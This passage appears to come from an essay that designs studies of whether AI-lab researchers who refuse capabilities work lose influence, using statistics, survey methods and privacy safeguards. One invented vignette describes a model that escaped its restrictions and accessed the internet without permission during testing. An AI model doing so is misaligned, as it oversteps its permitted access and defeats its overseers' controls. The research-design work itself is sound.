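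The adjusted figure only approximates the penalty beyond role. If managers kept some refusers out of safety adviser posts because they had refused, the 1.5 includes part of the penalty. The ten refusers who got into planning teams may also be exceptionally able, in which case an average refuser would be more than one proposal behind in those teams.

Comparing applications for posts that involve no capabilities work would help with the first problem. If 40% of the colleagues' applications succeeded and only 25% of the refusers' did, the difference would count as part of the penalty for refusing, assuming the applicants were equally qualified. Refusers who expect to be turned down may not apply, so the investigators should count applications as well as successes.

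### How many refusers the study needs

Suppose 30% of comparison colleagues win a promotion within two years and only 20% of refusers do. Investigators usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting such a gap (80% power), using the 5% test for ruling out chance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

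where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two promotion rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.3 and 0.2, this is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people in each group.

No lab is likely to have 290 known refusers, which would be more than half of OpenAI's 2025 research staff. The next table shows the smallest fall from 30% that a study could reliably detect with fewer refusers and 1,000 comparison colleagues.

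| Refusers | Smallest detectable fall | Promotion rate among refusers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23 points | 7% |
| 50 | 16 points | 14% |
| 100 | 12 points | 18% |
| 200 | 9 points | 21% |

These figures are approximate, and other standard formulas give 15 or 17 points for 50 refusers. A lab with 50 refusers could detect a penalty that halved their chance of promotion, but would probably miss one that cut it by a third. Adding comparison colleagues would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of refusers. Several labs would have to pool their data to get the about 150 refusers needed to detect a ten-point gap.

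A study that finds no significant difference can still be consistent with a large penalty. Suppose 11 of 50 refusers (22%) win promotion, compared with 30% of 1,000 colleagues. The margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 20 points to a rise of four. A lab that announced "no evidence of a penalty" on this basis would be misleading its staff.

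Outcomes that change every quarter give more precise results than promotions. With 50 refusers and 1,000 others, investigators who measured adopted proposals once, after the request, could detect a gap of about 0.41 standard deviations. If they instead compared each person's average over the four quarters before the request with her average over the four quarters after it, they could detect a gap of about 0.18 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between any two quarters. The gap they could detect is smaller because each person is compared with her own earlier record. This is another reason to make adopted proposals the main outcome.

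### People who leave

Refusers who leave the lab have no later review seats or promotions to compare. If they leave at a different rate from their colleagues, as the turnover figures for safety staff suggest they might, the people who remain are no longer a fair comparison. Suppose a study starts with 100 refusers and 100 matched colleagues and finds this two years later:

| | Refusers | Colleagues |
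|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| Still at the lab | 60 | 80 |
| Of those, on release reviews | 10 (17%) | 24 (30%) |

Among those who stayed, refusers are 13 points less likely to sit on release reviews. This gap overstates the effect of refusal on people who would have stayed whether or not they refused if the refusers with the best prospects left, and understates it if those with the worst prospects left.

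*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) introduced a way to calculate how far such a comparison could be wrong, now known as Lee bounds. Here the method applies to people who would stay at the lab whether or not they refused. Twenty more colleagues than refusers stayed, so 20 of the 80 colleagues would have left if they had refused. Nobody can tell which 20, so the method uses the two extreme cases.

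If none of those 20 sits on release reviews, removing them leaves 24 of 60 people with seats, or 40%, compared with 17% of refusers, so refusal lowers the chance of a seat by 23 points. If all 20 have seats, removing them leaves four of 60, or 7%, and refusal raises the chance by ten points. The true effect lies between minus 23 and plus ten points, so the data do not show whether refusal reduced or increased this form of influence. With groups this small, chance would widen the range further.

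The calculation assumes that the two groups were comparable at the start, as random assignment would have made them. It also assumes that refusing never makes someone stay who would otherwise have left, which may well be false at an AI lab. Colette might have resigned in disgust if she had joined the pretraining team, so refusing may have kept her at the lab. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero but Lee's range runs from 0.02 to 1.46, because the treatment pushed some people in the opposite direction from the rest.

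Lee describes an alternative by Zhang and Rubin that does not need this assumption. In the example, 20% of people leave if they do not refuse and 40% leave if they do. Even if no one would leave in both cases, at least 40% would stay either way. Those 40 people could hold all or none of the ten seats among the refusers who stayed, and the equivalent 40 could hold all or none of the 24 seats among their colleagues. The effect could then be anywhere from minus 60 to plus 25 points, a range so wide that it is almost useless.

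More information about each person can narrow the range considerably. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains how to apply the method separately to people with different characteristics. Suppose half of each original group was senior and half junior, and the same totals break down like this:

| | Refusers who stayed | Of those, on reviews | Colleagues who stayed | Of those, on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
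| Senior | 30 | 9 | 40 | 22 |
| Junior | 30 | 1 | 40 | 2 |

The investigators now remove ten colleagues from each rank. Only two junior colleagues have seats, so the people removed hold at most 12 seats, ten senior and two junior. At least 12 of the remaining 60 colleagues, or 20%, therefore have seats. The effect now lies between minus 23 and minus three percentage points, so refusal reduced the chance of a seat under Lee's assumptions, before allowing for random variation. A lab's detailed records on grade and specialism could therefore establish whether refusal reduced the chance of a seat when the totals can't.

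The width of the range depends more on the difference between the two groups' leaving rates than on how many people leave. Lee developed the method to study Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. Researchers could observe wages only for people who had a job. At one point, wages were missing for about 54% of participants, yet the estimated effect on wages lay between 4.2% and 4.3%, because the programme had barely changed the number of people in work. If refusers and their colleagues left at the same rate, investigators could compare those who stayed without removing anyone, as long as refusing had not made anyone stay.

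Another approach is to count everyone who leaves as having no seat on release reviews. Then 10% of the original refusers and 24% of their colleagues have a seat, a gap of 14 points. According to Lee, most evaluations of job training do something similar by counting people without a job as earning nothing. The gap measures how much refusal reduces a researcher's chance of being at the lab with a seat, but not how colleagues will treat a refuser who wants to stay.

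Investigators should also distinguish resignations from dismissals. A researcher who leaves for a better job and one the lab dismisses both disappear from the records, but only the dismissal could be a direct penalty for refusing. Since employers and former employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal, investigators should record what happened separately from each side's explanation.

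### Skill, tact and loss of influence before the refusal

The equation removes differences between people that have a constant effect. If Colette is blunter than her colleagues and this has always meant one fewer adopted proposal a quarter, αᵢ accounts for it. But bluntness may lose her more proposals after she becomes senior and has to persuade other teams. Her influence would then fall relative to her colleagues' even if nobody minded the refusal.

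*Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) offers a method for when the groups' outcomes would have diverged anyway. But it can estimate the effect only for some of the dates on which people refused, so a study with 50 refusers would have even fewer it could use.

A simpler check is to calculate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose refusers are 10 percentage points less likely to be promoted than other researchers, and tactless people are 20 points less likely than tactful ones. Tact could explain the whole gap only if the share of tactless people were 50 points higher among refusers. If colleagues' comments from before the request suggest that the share was 10 points higher, tact explains only 2 points of the gap. The same calculation works for skill, although ratings will probably measure skill better than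 tact.

People may also refuse because they have already lost influence. A researcher whose managers no longer take her advice has less to lose by turning down their next request. Comparing refusers with their colleagues in the quarters before the request would help to reveal this. The table shows three invented patterns in the percentage-point gap between the two groups' shares of proposals adopted.

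| What happened | Two years before | One year before | One quarter before | Six months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal reduced influence | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Refusers lost influence first | 0 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| A temporary setback prompted the refusal | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

This is why the equation uses a baseline a year before the request. Many event studies use the last period before the event, but here that would make refusing appear to have raised influence by ten points, when the refusers had only recovered from a temporary setback. An early baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because a gap that opened before the request might have kept growing without any refusal.

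A flat line before the request is reassuring but not conclusive, because a study with few refusers could easily miss a small decline in the preceding year. Interviews might reveal what the records leave out, for instance that Colette had lost an argument about the previous model a month before her manager offered the transfer.

### Small groups and privacy

A lab may have only a handful of documented refusers, but a study of them can still be useful if the results all point the same way. Suppose five refusers are each in a separate matched set of five people, and each has the least influence in her set. If refusal made no difference and everyone in a set had an equal chance of coming last, the chance of this result would be 1 in 3,125. In *Inference for treatment effects of job training on wages*, Blanco and Bia combine this kind of exact calculation with bounds for missing outcomes to avoid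 relying on large-sample approximations.

Small groups make it easy to identify people. If a report says that the interpretability team's only refuser lost half her computing power, everyone on the team will know who she is. Comparing averages can also reveal one person's figures. Suppose a draft gives an average of two adopted proposals for five refusers, then one person withdraws and the final version gives an average of 1.5 for the remaining four. The totals are ten and six, so the person who withdrew had four.

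The study could cause the harm it is meant to measure. Colette may have told only her manager why she turned down the transfer, and a spreadsheet of refusers would reveal her reason to people who decide on promotions. An outside investigator should therefore keep the list of names and give the lab only combined results. Publishing a single version of those results, with no figure for fewer than about ten people, would make it much harder to identify individuals. Pooling data from several labs would improve privacy and increase the sample size.

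Asking refusers for permission protects them, but those who fared worst may be the least willing to take part. In Britain and the European Union, data that reveal someone's philosophical beliefs have extra legal protection, and a record of a moral refusal may qualify. The investigators would need legal advice before collecting such records, particularly if they wanted to include people who had not agreed.

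### Who could obtain the records

The lab could start immediately because it already has the files, and it has a motive because researchers with rare skills are expensive to lose. But its lawyers may advise against looking, because a finding that refusers suffer would help any who later sued. Staff would also have good reason to doubt a favourable result that nobody outside the company had checked. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a survey of its staff. If only ten refusers sit on release reviews, misclassifying one would change the result by nearly two points.

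An outside auditor would be more credible, and Anthropic has already given one a good deal of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that it saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. A study of refusal would need more than employee-like access, because ordinary employees cannot read their colleagues' performance reviews.

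The auditor would also need the freedom to publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. It could also disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

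A study of refusal should give a lab less reason to remove evidence. The public needs to know only that refusers got, say, 20% less of the computing power they asked for than their colleagues did, not how much Colette received or what she used it for. The lab and the auditor could agree before the work starts that the auditor will publish the main result whatever it is, and that the lab may remove only technical details.

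Regulators could require some access, but current laws were not written to address this question. In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that they define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may conduct these audits. An auditor checking whether a lab protects whistleblowers as SB 53 requires might have grounds to examine some personnel files. But refusing lawful work is not whistleblowing, so most refusals would fall outside that audit.

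A newer proposal, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors inside major AI companies in California (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). These auditors might see how release reviews work from day to day, but they would have little reason to compare promotions unless lawmakers made examining staff influence part of their duties.

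A recognised union could obtain other information, because British employers have to give it certain information it needs for bargaining. They do not have to disclose details about a named individual without that person's consent. DeepMind staff could volunteer their own records, and many employees in Britain and California can ask their employer for a copy of the data it holds about them. Researchers who refused capabilities work could pool these copies, but they would lack a comparison group unless colleagues who had accepted such work did the same.

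A court can order a company to produce records that it would not release voluntarily. If a researcher sued a lab in the United States for retaliation, she could ask for evidence of how it treated similar colleagues, which a matched comparison needs. But judges limit these requests to relevant and proportionate evidence, and often order the parties to keep the documents confidential. Many disputes settle before the evidence becomes public, or go to private arbitration. A lawsuit might therefore reveal what happened to one refuser and a few of her colleagues, but is unlikely to provide data on the 150 refusers that a reliable study of promotions would need.

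## Testing the claim with surveys, experiments and public data

A lab that will not open its personnel files may still let researchers survey its staff, and outsiders can reach many employees without the lab's permission. Some of these tests would take weeks rather than years, but the quickest ones cover only the argument discount, and none covers all three versions of the claim.

### The same objection from different authors

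The simplest way to test for an argument discount is to show everyone the same objection and change only the description of its author. The software company Atlassian used this design to study attitudes to AI. It asked 961 American office workers to rate identical pieces of writing and told some of them that AI had helped produce them. Those readers rated the author as lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation. A label can therefore change what people think of an author, though not necessarily whether they would act on the author's advice.

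At a frontier lab, the text could be an objection to a release. Staff would find this realistic, since Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that such worries are common enough at the two companies to reach journalists. A vignette, or short invented scenario, might read:

> Your lab plans to release a model on Monday. Robin, who has tested models here for four years, sends you a memo: "In 3 of 40 test runs, the model got round its restrictions and used the internet without permission. I repeated the tests and got the same result. We should delay the release by two weeks to find the cause." Last month, Robin's manager asked Robin to spend half of each week making the next model better at coding.

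Each reader then sees one of three endings, picked at random.

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Capabilities work | Robin agreed and started last week. |
| Refusal | Robin declined, not wanting to help make models more capable, and still tests models full-time. |
| Open opposition | Robin agreed and started last week, but told a company meeting that the lab should stop making models more capable. |

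Robin has almost the same experience in every version, because readers might reasonably put more trust in the judgement of a Robin who had spent a year on pretraining. In the opponent version, Robin does capabilities work, as Farida does, so a lower rating for that version must be a reaction to the opposition. All versions use a name that suits a man or a woman because McClean and colleagues found that listeners responded differently to Eric and Erica.

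Readers would rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they support the delay, how convincing they find the memo, how willing they would be to invite Robin to the release meeting, and how much they would like to work with Robin. Support for the delay should be the main outcome because it is the closest measure of influence.

The number of readers needed for each version is about

*n* = 2 × 7.85 / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and 7.85 again comes from 80% power and the 5% significance test. For *d* = 0.3 this gives 15.7 / 0.09, or about 175 people per version and 525 for all three. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the study could detect a gap of just under half a point.

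Safety staff alone could not supply that many readers. Olson suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that everyone at the companies who works on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The readers should come from all the technical staff anyway, because a researcher who refuses capabilities work has to persuade colleagues outside safety too.

Managers are even scarcer. With 60 of them, or 20 per version, the study could detect only gaps of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If each manager instead rated three different memos, one with each ending, the smallest detectable gap would fall to about 0.4, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between one manager's ratings of any two memos. But a manager who sees all three endings will probably guess the study's purpose and try to look fair.

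The vignette could also show why readers discount a refuser. Half of them could read that Robin has objected to only two of the last 20 releases. If the discount disappears for those readers, the others had probably assumed that refusers object to everything. If it remains, resentment becomes a more likely cause. Detecting a change of 0.3 standard deviations in the discount would take about 1,400 readers, even without the open-opposition version.

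Respondents risk nothing by supporting a delay in an invented scenario, and the average respondent may not resemble the people in charge. Even if 500 engineers treated Robin fairly, the two executives who rank OpenAI's projects could still ignore everyone who refuses capabilities work. The vignette also cannot show whether a researcher's role affects how they are treated, because Robin always has the same main job.

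### Hiding the names on real proposals

Blind review can test whether a lab discounts arguments from researchers who refuse capabilities work when something is at stake. Suppose a lab ranks 300 proposals for computing power, as OpenAI did every month or two. It could ask four reviewers to score each proposal out of ten, two with the author's name and two without. An outside researcher who knows which authors have refused capabilities work would then compare the scores.

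| Authors | Name shown | Name hidden | Effect of showing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusers | 5.2 | 6.0 | −0.8 |
| Colleagues of similar rank | 6.4 | 6.5 | −0.1 |

Showing the name lowers refusers' scores by 0.7 points more than it lowers their colleagues' scores, and this difference is the discount. Refusers score half a point lower even when nobody knows who they are, perhaps because they ask for bigger changes. Anyone who saw only the scores with names would find a gap of 1.2 points and might attribute all of it to prejudice.

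If refusers wrote 30 of the 300 proposals in each round, two rounds could detect a discount of about 0.6 points. This assumes that reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1.5 and that the proposals are independent. In practice, a few people would write many of the refusers' proposals, so the study would need more rounds.

Reviewers will also recognise some authors from the subject or the style. If they recognise 40% of the refusers and mark them down as usual, a true discount of 0.7 points will look like about 0.4. Asking reviewers to guess each author would show how often this happens, and rewriting every proposal in the same plain style would make it less common.

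Reviewers sometimes need to know who would do the work, so the lab could have them judge the idea without names first, then see the names and judge whether the team can carry it out. Blind review would still miss proposals that refusers never submit and decisions that managers make informally.

### Mapping who gets consulted

A staff survey can ask each person to recall the last important decision they made about training, release, computing power or staffing. They would then name up to five people they consulted beforehand and say whose advice changed the decision.

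The answers form a network, with an arrow from each decision-maker to each adviser. A simple influence score for person *j* is

Iⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢaᵢⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if person *i* says that *j*'s advice changed the decision and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is *i*'s share of the lab's important decisions. Suppose six engineers, each responsible for 1% of those decisions, name Colette. One engineer and a research director responsible for 30% name Henrik. Henrik scores 31% and Colette 6%, although three times as many people named her.

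The example also shows how much such a map can depend on one person's response. If the research director skips the survey, Henrik's score falls from 31% to 1%. A 90% response rate is of little use if the people who run the lab are in the missing 10%, so the investigators should report the rate for senior decision-makers separately. They should also agree on the weights before they see any answers.

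The survey can measure the penalty beyond role if it compares Colette with people who had the same job when her manager offered the transfer. A single survey cannot show whether she lost influence before or after she refused, so the investigators would need to repeat it each year. They would also have to ask respondents whether they had refused capabilities work and who knew.

Managers and staff should both take part, because they may describe the same workplace differently. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports signs of a widening gap between what leaders believe and what employees experience. It describes a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, in which three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour. Those employees used AI in ordinary jobs rather than at AI labs. At a lab, the names in the network would help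 to check a manager's claim to consult refusers as often as anyone else.

### Asking for admissions

A network survey needs names, so people are unlikely to admit anything sensitive in it. A list experiment lets them do so without the investigators knowing who did. Half the staff, picked at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle" and "I have worked at another AI company". The other half see the same four and a sensitive one: "I have kept quiet about a safety concern to protect my career." Everyone reports only how many statements are true of them.

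Suppose five people see each list.

| List | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four statements | 1, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.0 |
| Five statements | 2, 3, 1, 3, 2 | 2.2 |

The two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so the extra 0.2 comes from the sensitive one. This gives an estimate that 20% of staff have kept quiet. But if one more person in the second group had owned a bicycle, that group's average would have been 2.4 and the estimate would have doubled to 40%.

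Only large samples even out such accidents. If the answers have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate accurate to within five percentage points takes about 3,070 people per list, or more than 6,000 in total. A direct question would need about 250, if people answered it honestly. Choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person makes the answers vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.6, about 2,200 people in total would be enough.

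A list experiment would be far too imprecise to use on refusers alone. If a lab had 50 refusers and 25 saw each list, the margin of error would be about 55 percentage points. The method could estimate how common self-censorship is across several labs, or how many people admit to discounting a refuser's arguments, but not how refusers differ from everyone else. The harmless statements should also be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them, because anyone who answers "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one.

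### Existing surveys of lab staff

The closest existing survey is by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees. It is open to anyone at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core survey takes five minutes, and people can also complete a ten-minute extension or book an interview. The questions cover awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and where employees can take them. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the questions.

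AIWI does not appear to have published any results or a response rate for its survey. The survey's listed topics do not include refusing capabilities work. Respondents do not have to name their employer, so comparing labs would be difficult.

AIWI's survey shows how hard it is to verify that anonymous respondents work at a lab. AIWI relies partly on how it recruits people and partly on trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors. A nervous employee could well notice the contradiction and abandon the survey.

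*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. As reasons, 42% cited a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited a fear of losing equity.

The headline calls these safety concerns, but the question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, so someone who said nothing about an exaggerated sales slide would count. "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of frontier labs. The response rate does not appear to be public. The survey suggests that silence is common in the industry, but it cannot show whether refusers keep quiet more than others, or whether those who spoke up lost influence.

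The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) drew on a survey with a known response rate, but it surveyed companies rather than their employees. A company can describe its whistleblowing policy accurately without knowing whether its staff trust it. Five of the nine companies replied, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

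Some older testimony comes closer to the claim. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". Sumability's *AI Lab Workers Flag Safety Gaps as U.S. Policies Lag*, a short digest of what seems to be the same report, lists a fear that speaking out means losing influence. This fear can keep people silent even if it is mistaken, so a new survey should ask about specific past decisions as well as fears.

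### What public careers can show

Anyone can collect researchers' job titles, paper authorship, later employers, and credits in the reports that labs publish with new models, but these records don't show who refused capabilities work. A researcher credited for pretraining on one model and for safety on the next may have refused further capabilities work, or her manager may have moved her, as Anthropic moved many people during its six-week delay.

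Job titles are often too vague to show a person's rank or specialism. In akrolsmir's copy of the July letter's signatures, many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are listed only as "Member of Technical Staff".

Signatures on the letter would be a poor substitute for data on who refuses capabilities work, because some signatories are among the people most responsible for it. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's leads for pretraining data and pretraining systems. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording.

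Misidentifying who refused can hide a real penalty. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom have refused capabilities work. Over two years, 20% of the refusers and 30% of the others are promoted. An outside investigator labels people as refusers if they disappear from the pretraining credits. This method correctly identifies 40 of the 50 refusers but also mislabels 95 other researchers.

| Investigator's label | Actual refusers | Others | Promotions | Promotion rate |
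|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuser | 40 | 95 | 8 + 28.5 = 36.5 | 27.0% |
| Not a refuser | 10 | 855 | 2 + 256.5 = 258.5 | 29.9% |

The true gap of ten percentage points has shrunk to less than three, even though the label identifies 80% of refusers and wrongly includes only 10% of the others. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (*p* − *q*)

where *p* is the share of actual refusers among people with the label and *q* is their share among people without it. Here *p* is about 30% and *q* about 1%. Detecting a gap this small would take a study with five to six times as many researchers in total as detecting the true one.

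The formula assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to promotion. If some people drop out of the pretraining credits because their work was poor, the label will also include people whose careers are failing, which may exaggerate the penalty or make one appear where none exists.

Public cases of dissent have a similar problem. AIWI examined six named whistleblowers and found that some change at the company followed in every case. One of them, Shane Jones, warned that a Microsoft image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft kept the product but later updated some of its safety features. However, people may remember these six cases partly because something changed, and the companies might have made some of the changes anyway.

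Public data can still help with the other tests. Old model reports list people to invite to interviews, including many who have never spoken to a journalist. Later job titles can show whether people who ignored a survey had different careers from those who answered. On their own, public records could reveal at most a gap in careers, not whether it comes from the role itself or from a penalty for refusing capabilities work.

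### Interviews with people who stayed

Interviews can uncover private refusals and explain what followed. They should be structured, which means that every interviewee gets the same questions in the same order. The interviewer would first ask for a timeline of the person's projects and any requests to change them, and only then about influence:

- Has a manager ever asked you to do work you did not want to do? What did you say, and who found out?
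- What was the last decision you tried to change before that, and what happened?
- What was the last one you tried to change afterwards?
- Which meetings or documents did you gain or lose access to in the following year?
- Who in a similar job had more say than you, and why?

The invitation and questions should not use the word "marginalised", because it would attract people with a grievance. Colleagues who accepted the same kind of request should get the same interview. Many of them will also have lost arguments, and without their answers to compare with hers, every disappointment in Colette's career would look like a result of her refusal.

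Researchers who refused capabilities work and are still happy at their lab are the hardest to recruit, and an open appeal will mostly miss them. The investigators should choose a complete group, such as everyone credited for safety work on a particular model, and invite each member personally. They could offer a 20-minute call and explain that uneventful careers are as useful to the study as dramatic ones. At the end of the call, they could ask each person to pass the invitation to someone else who refused such work and is still happy at the lab, without telling the investigators who it was.

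Suppose the group has 40 members and 25 agree to talk, of whom 11 (44%) say they lost influence. The share in the whole group is 28% if none of the other 15 lost influence, and 65% if all of them did. The investigators should publish that range. They should also compare people who answered the first invitation with those who needed three reminders, because the late responders may be more like the people who never replied.

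*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers because they share in the company's financial success or fear breaching a confidentiality agreement. It recommends holding private, credibly anonymous interviews and having management explain clearly what staff may say. The questions above can be answered without technical details, so a lab could approve them in advance without learning who took part.

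Former employees can often speak more freely, but they know less about the present, and how the job ended may affect how they remember it. The interviewer should ask for dated evidence that the person may lawfully share, such as a calendar entry. Even good interviews cannot measure the size of a penalty precisely, but they are better at finding out how it happens, for example whether colleagues stopped inviting refusers before or after managers did.

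### What to register in advance

Before collecting data, the investigators should post their definitions, questions, sample sizes and main outcomes in a date-stamped public registry. They should also state which results would count against the claim. Otherwise, its supporters could dismiss every unfavourable result by saying the study was too small.

For the vignette, 175 people per version give a margin of error of about 0.21 standard deviations. The investigators could register that a range entirely above zero supports an argument discount, and that a range entirely below 0.3 counts against a discount that large. They would then read the result like this:

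| Estimated discount for refusal | 95% range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.46 | Supports an argument discount |
| 0.15 | −0.06 to 0.36 | Settles nothing |
| 0.05 | −0.16 to 0.26 | Counts against a discount of 0.3 or more |

If readers treat both authors the same, the study has about an 80% chance of ruling out a discount of 0.3. Blind review would count against the claim if its range excluded a discount of 0.6 points. The yearly network survey would count against it if its range excluded a fall of more than, say, a fifth in refusers' scores relative to people who once held the same job. Public data should count against the claim only if the investigators first show how accurately they identify refusers.

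The plan should include how to interpret conflicting results. A discount in the vignette but not in blind review would suggest that people react to refusal in the abstract but judge real proposals on their merits. Blind review should then carry more weight, provided reviewers could not guess who wrote most of the proposals.

It should also say whether the claim covers star researchers. Curi wrote that some outspoken researchers had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety. The investigators should therefore report results for senior and junior staff separately, and decide who counts as senior before they know anyone's results.
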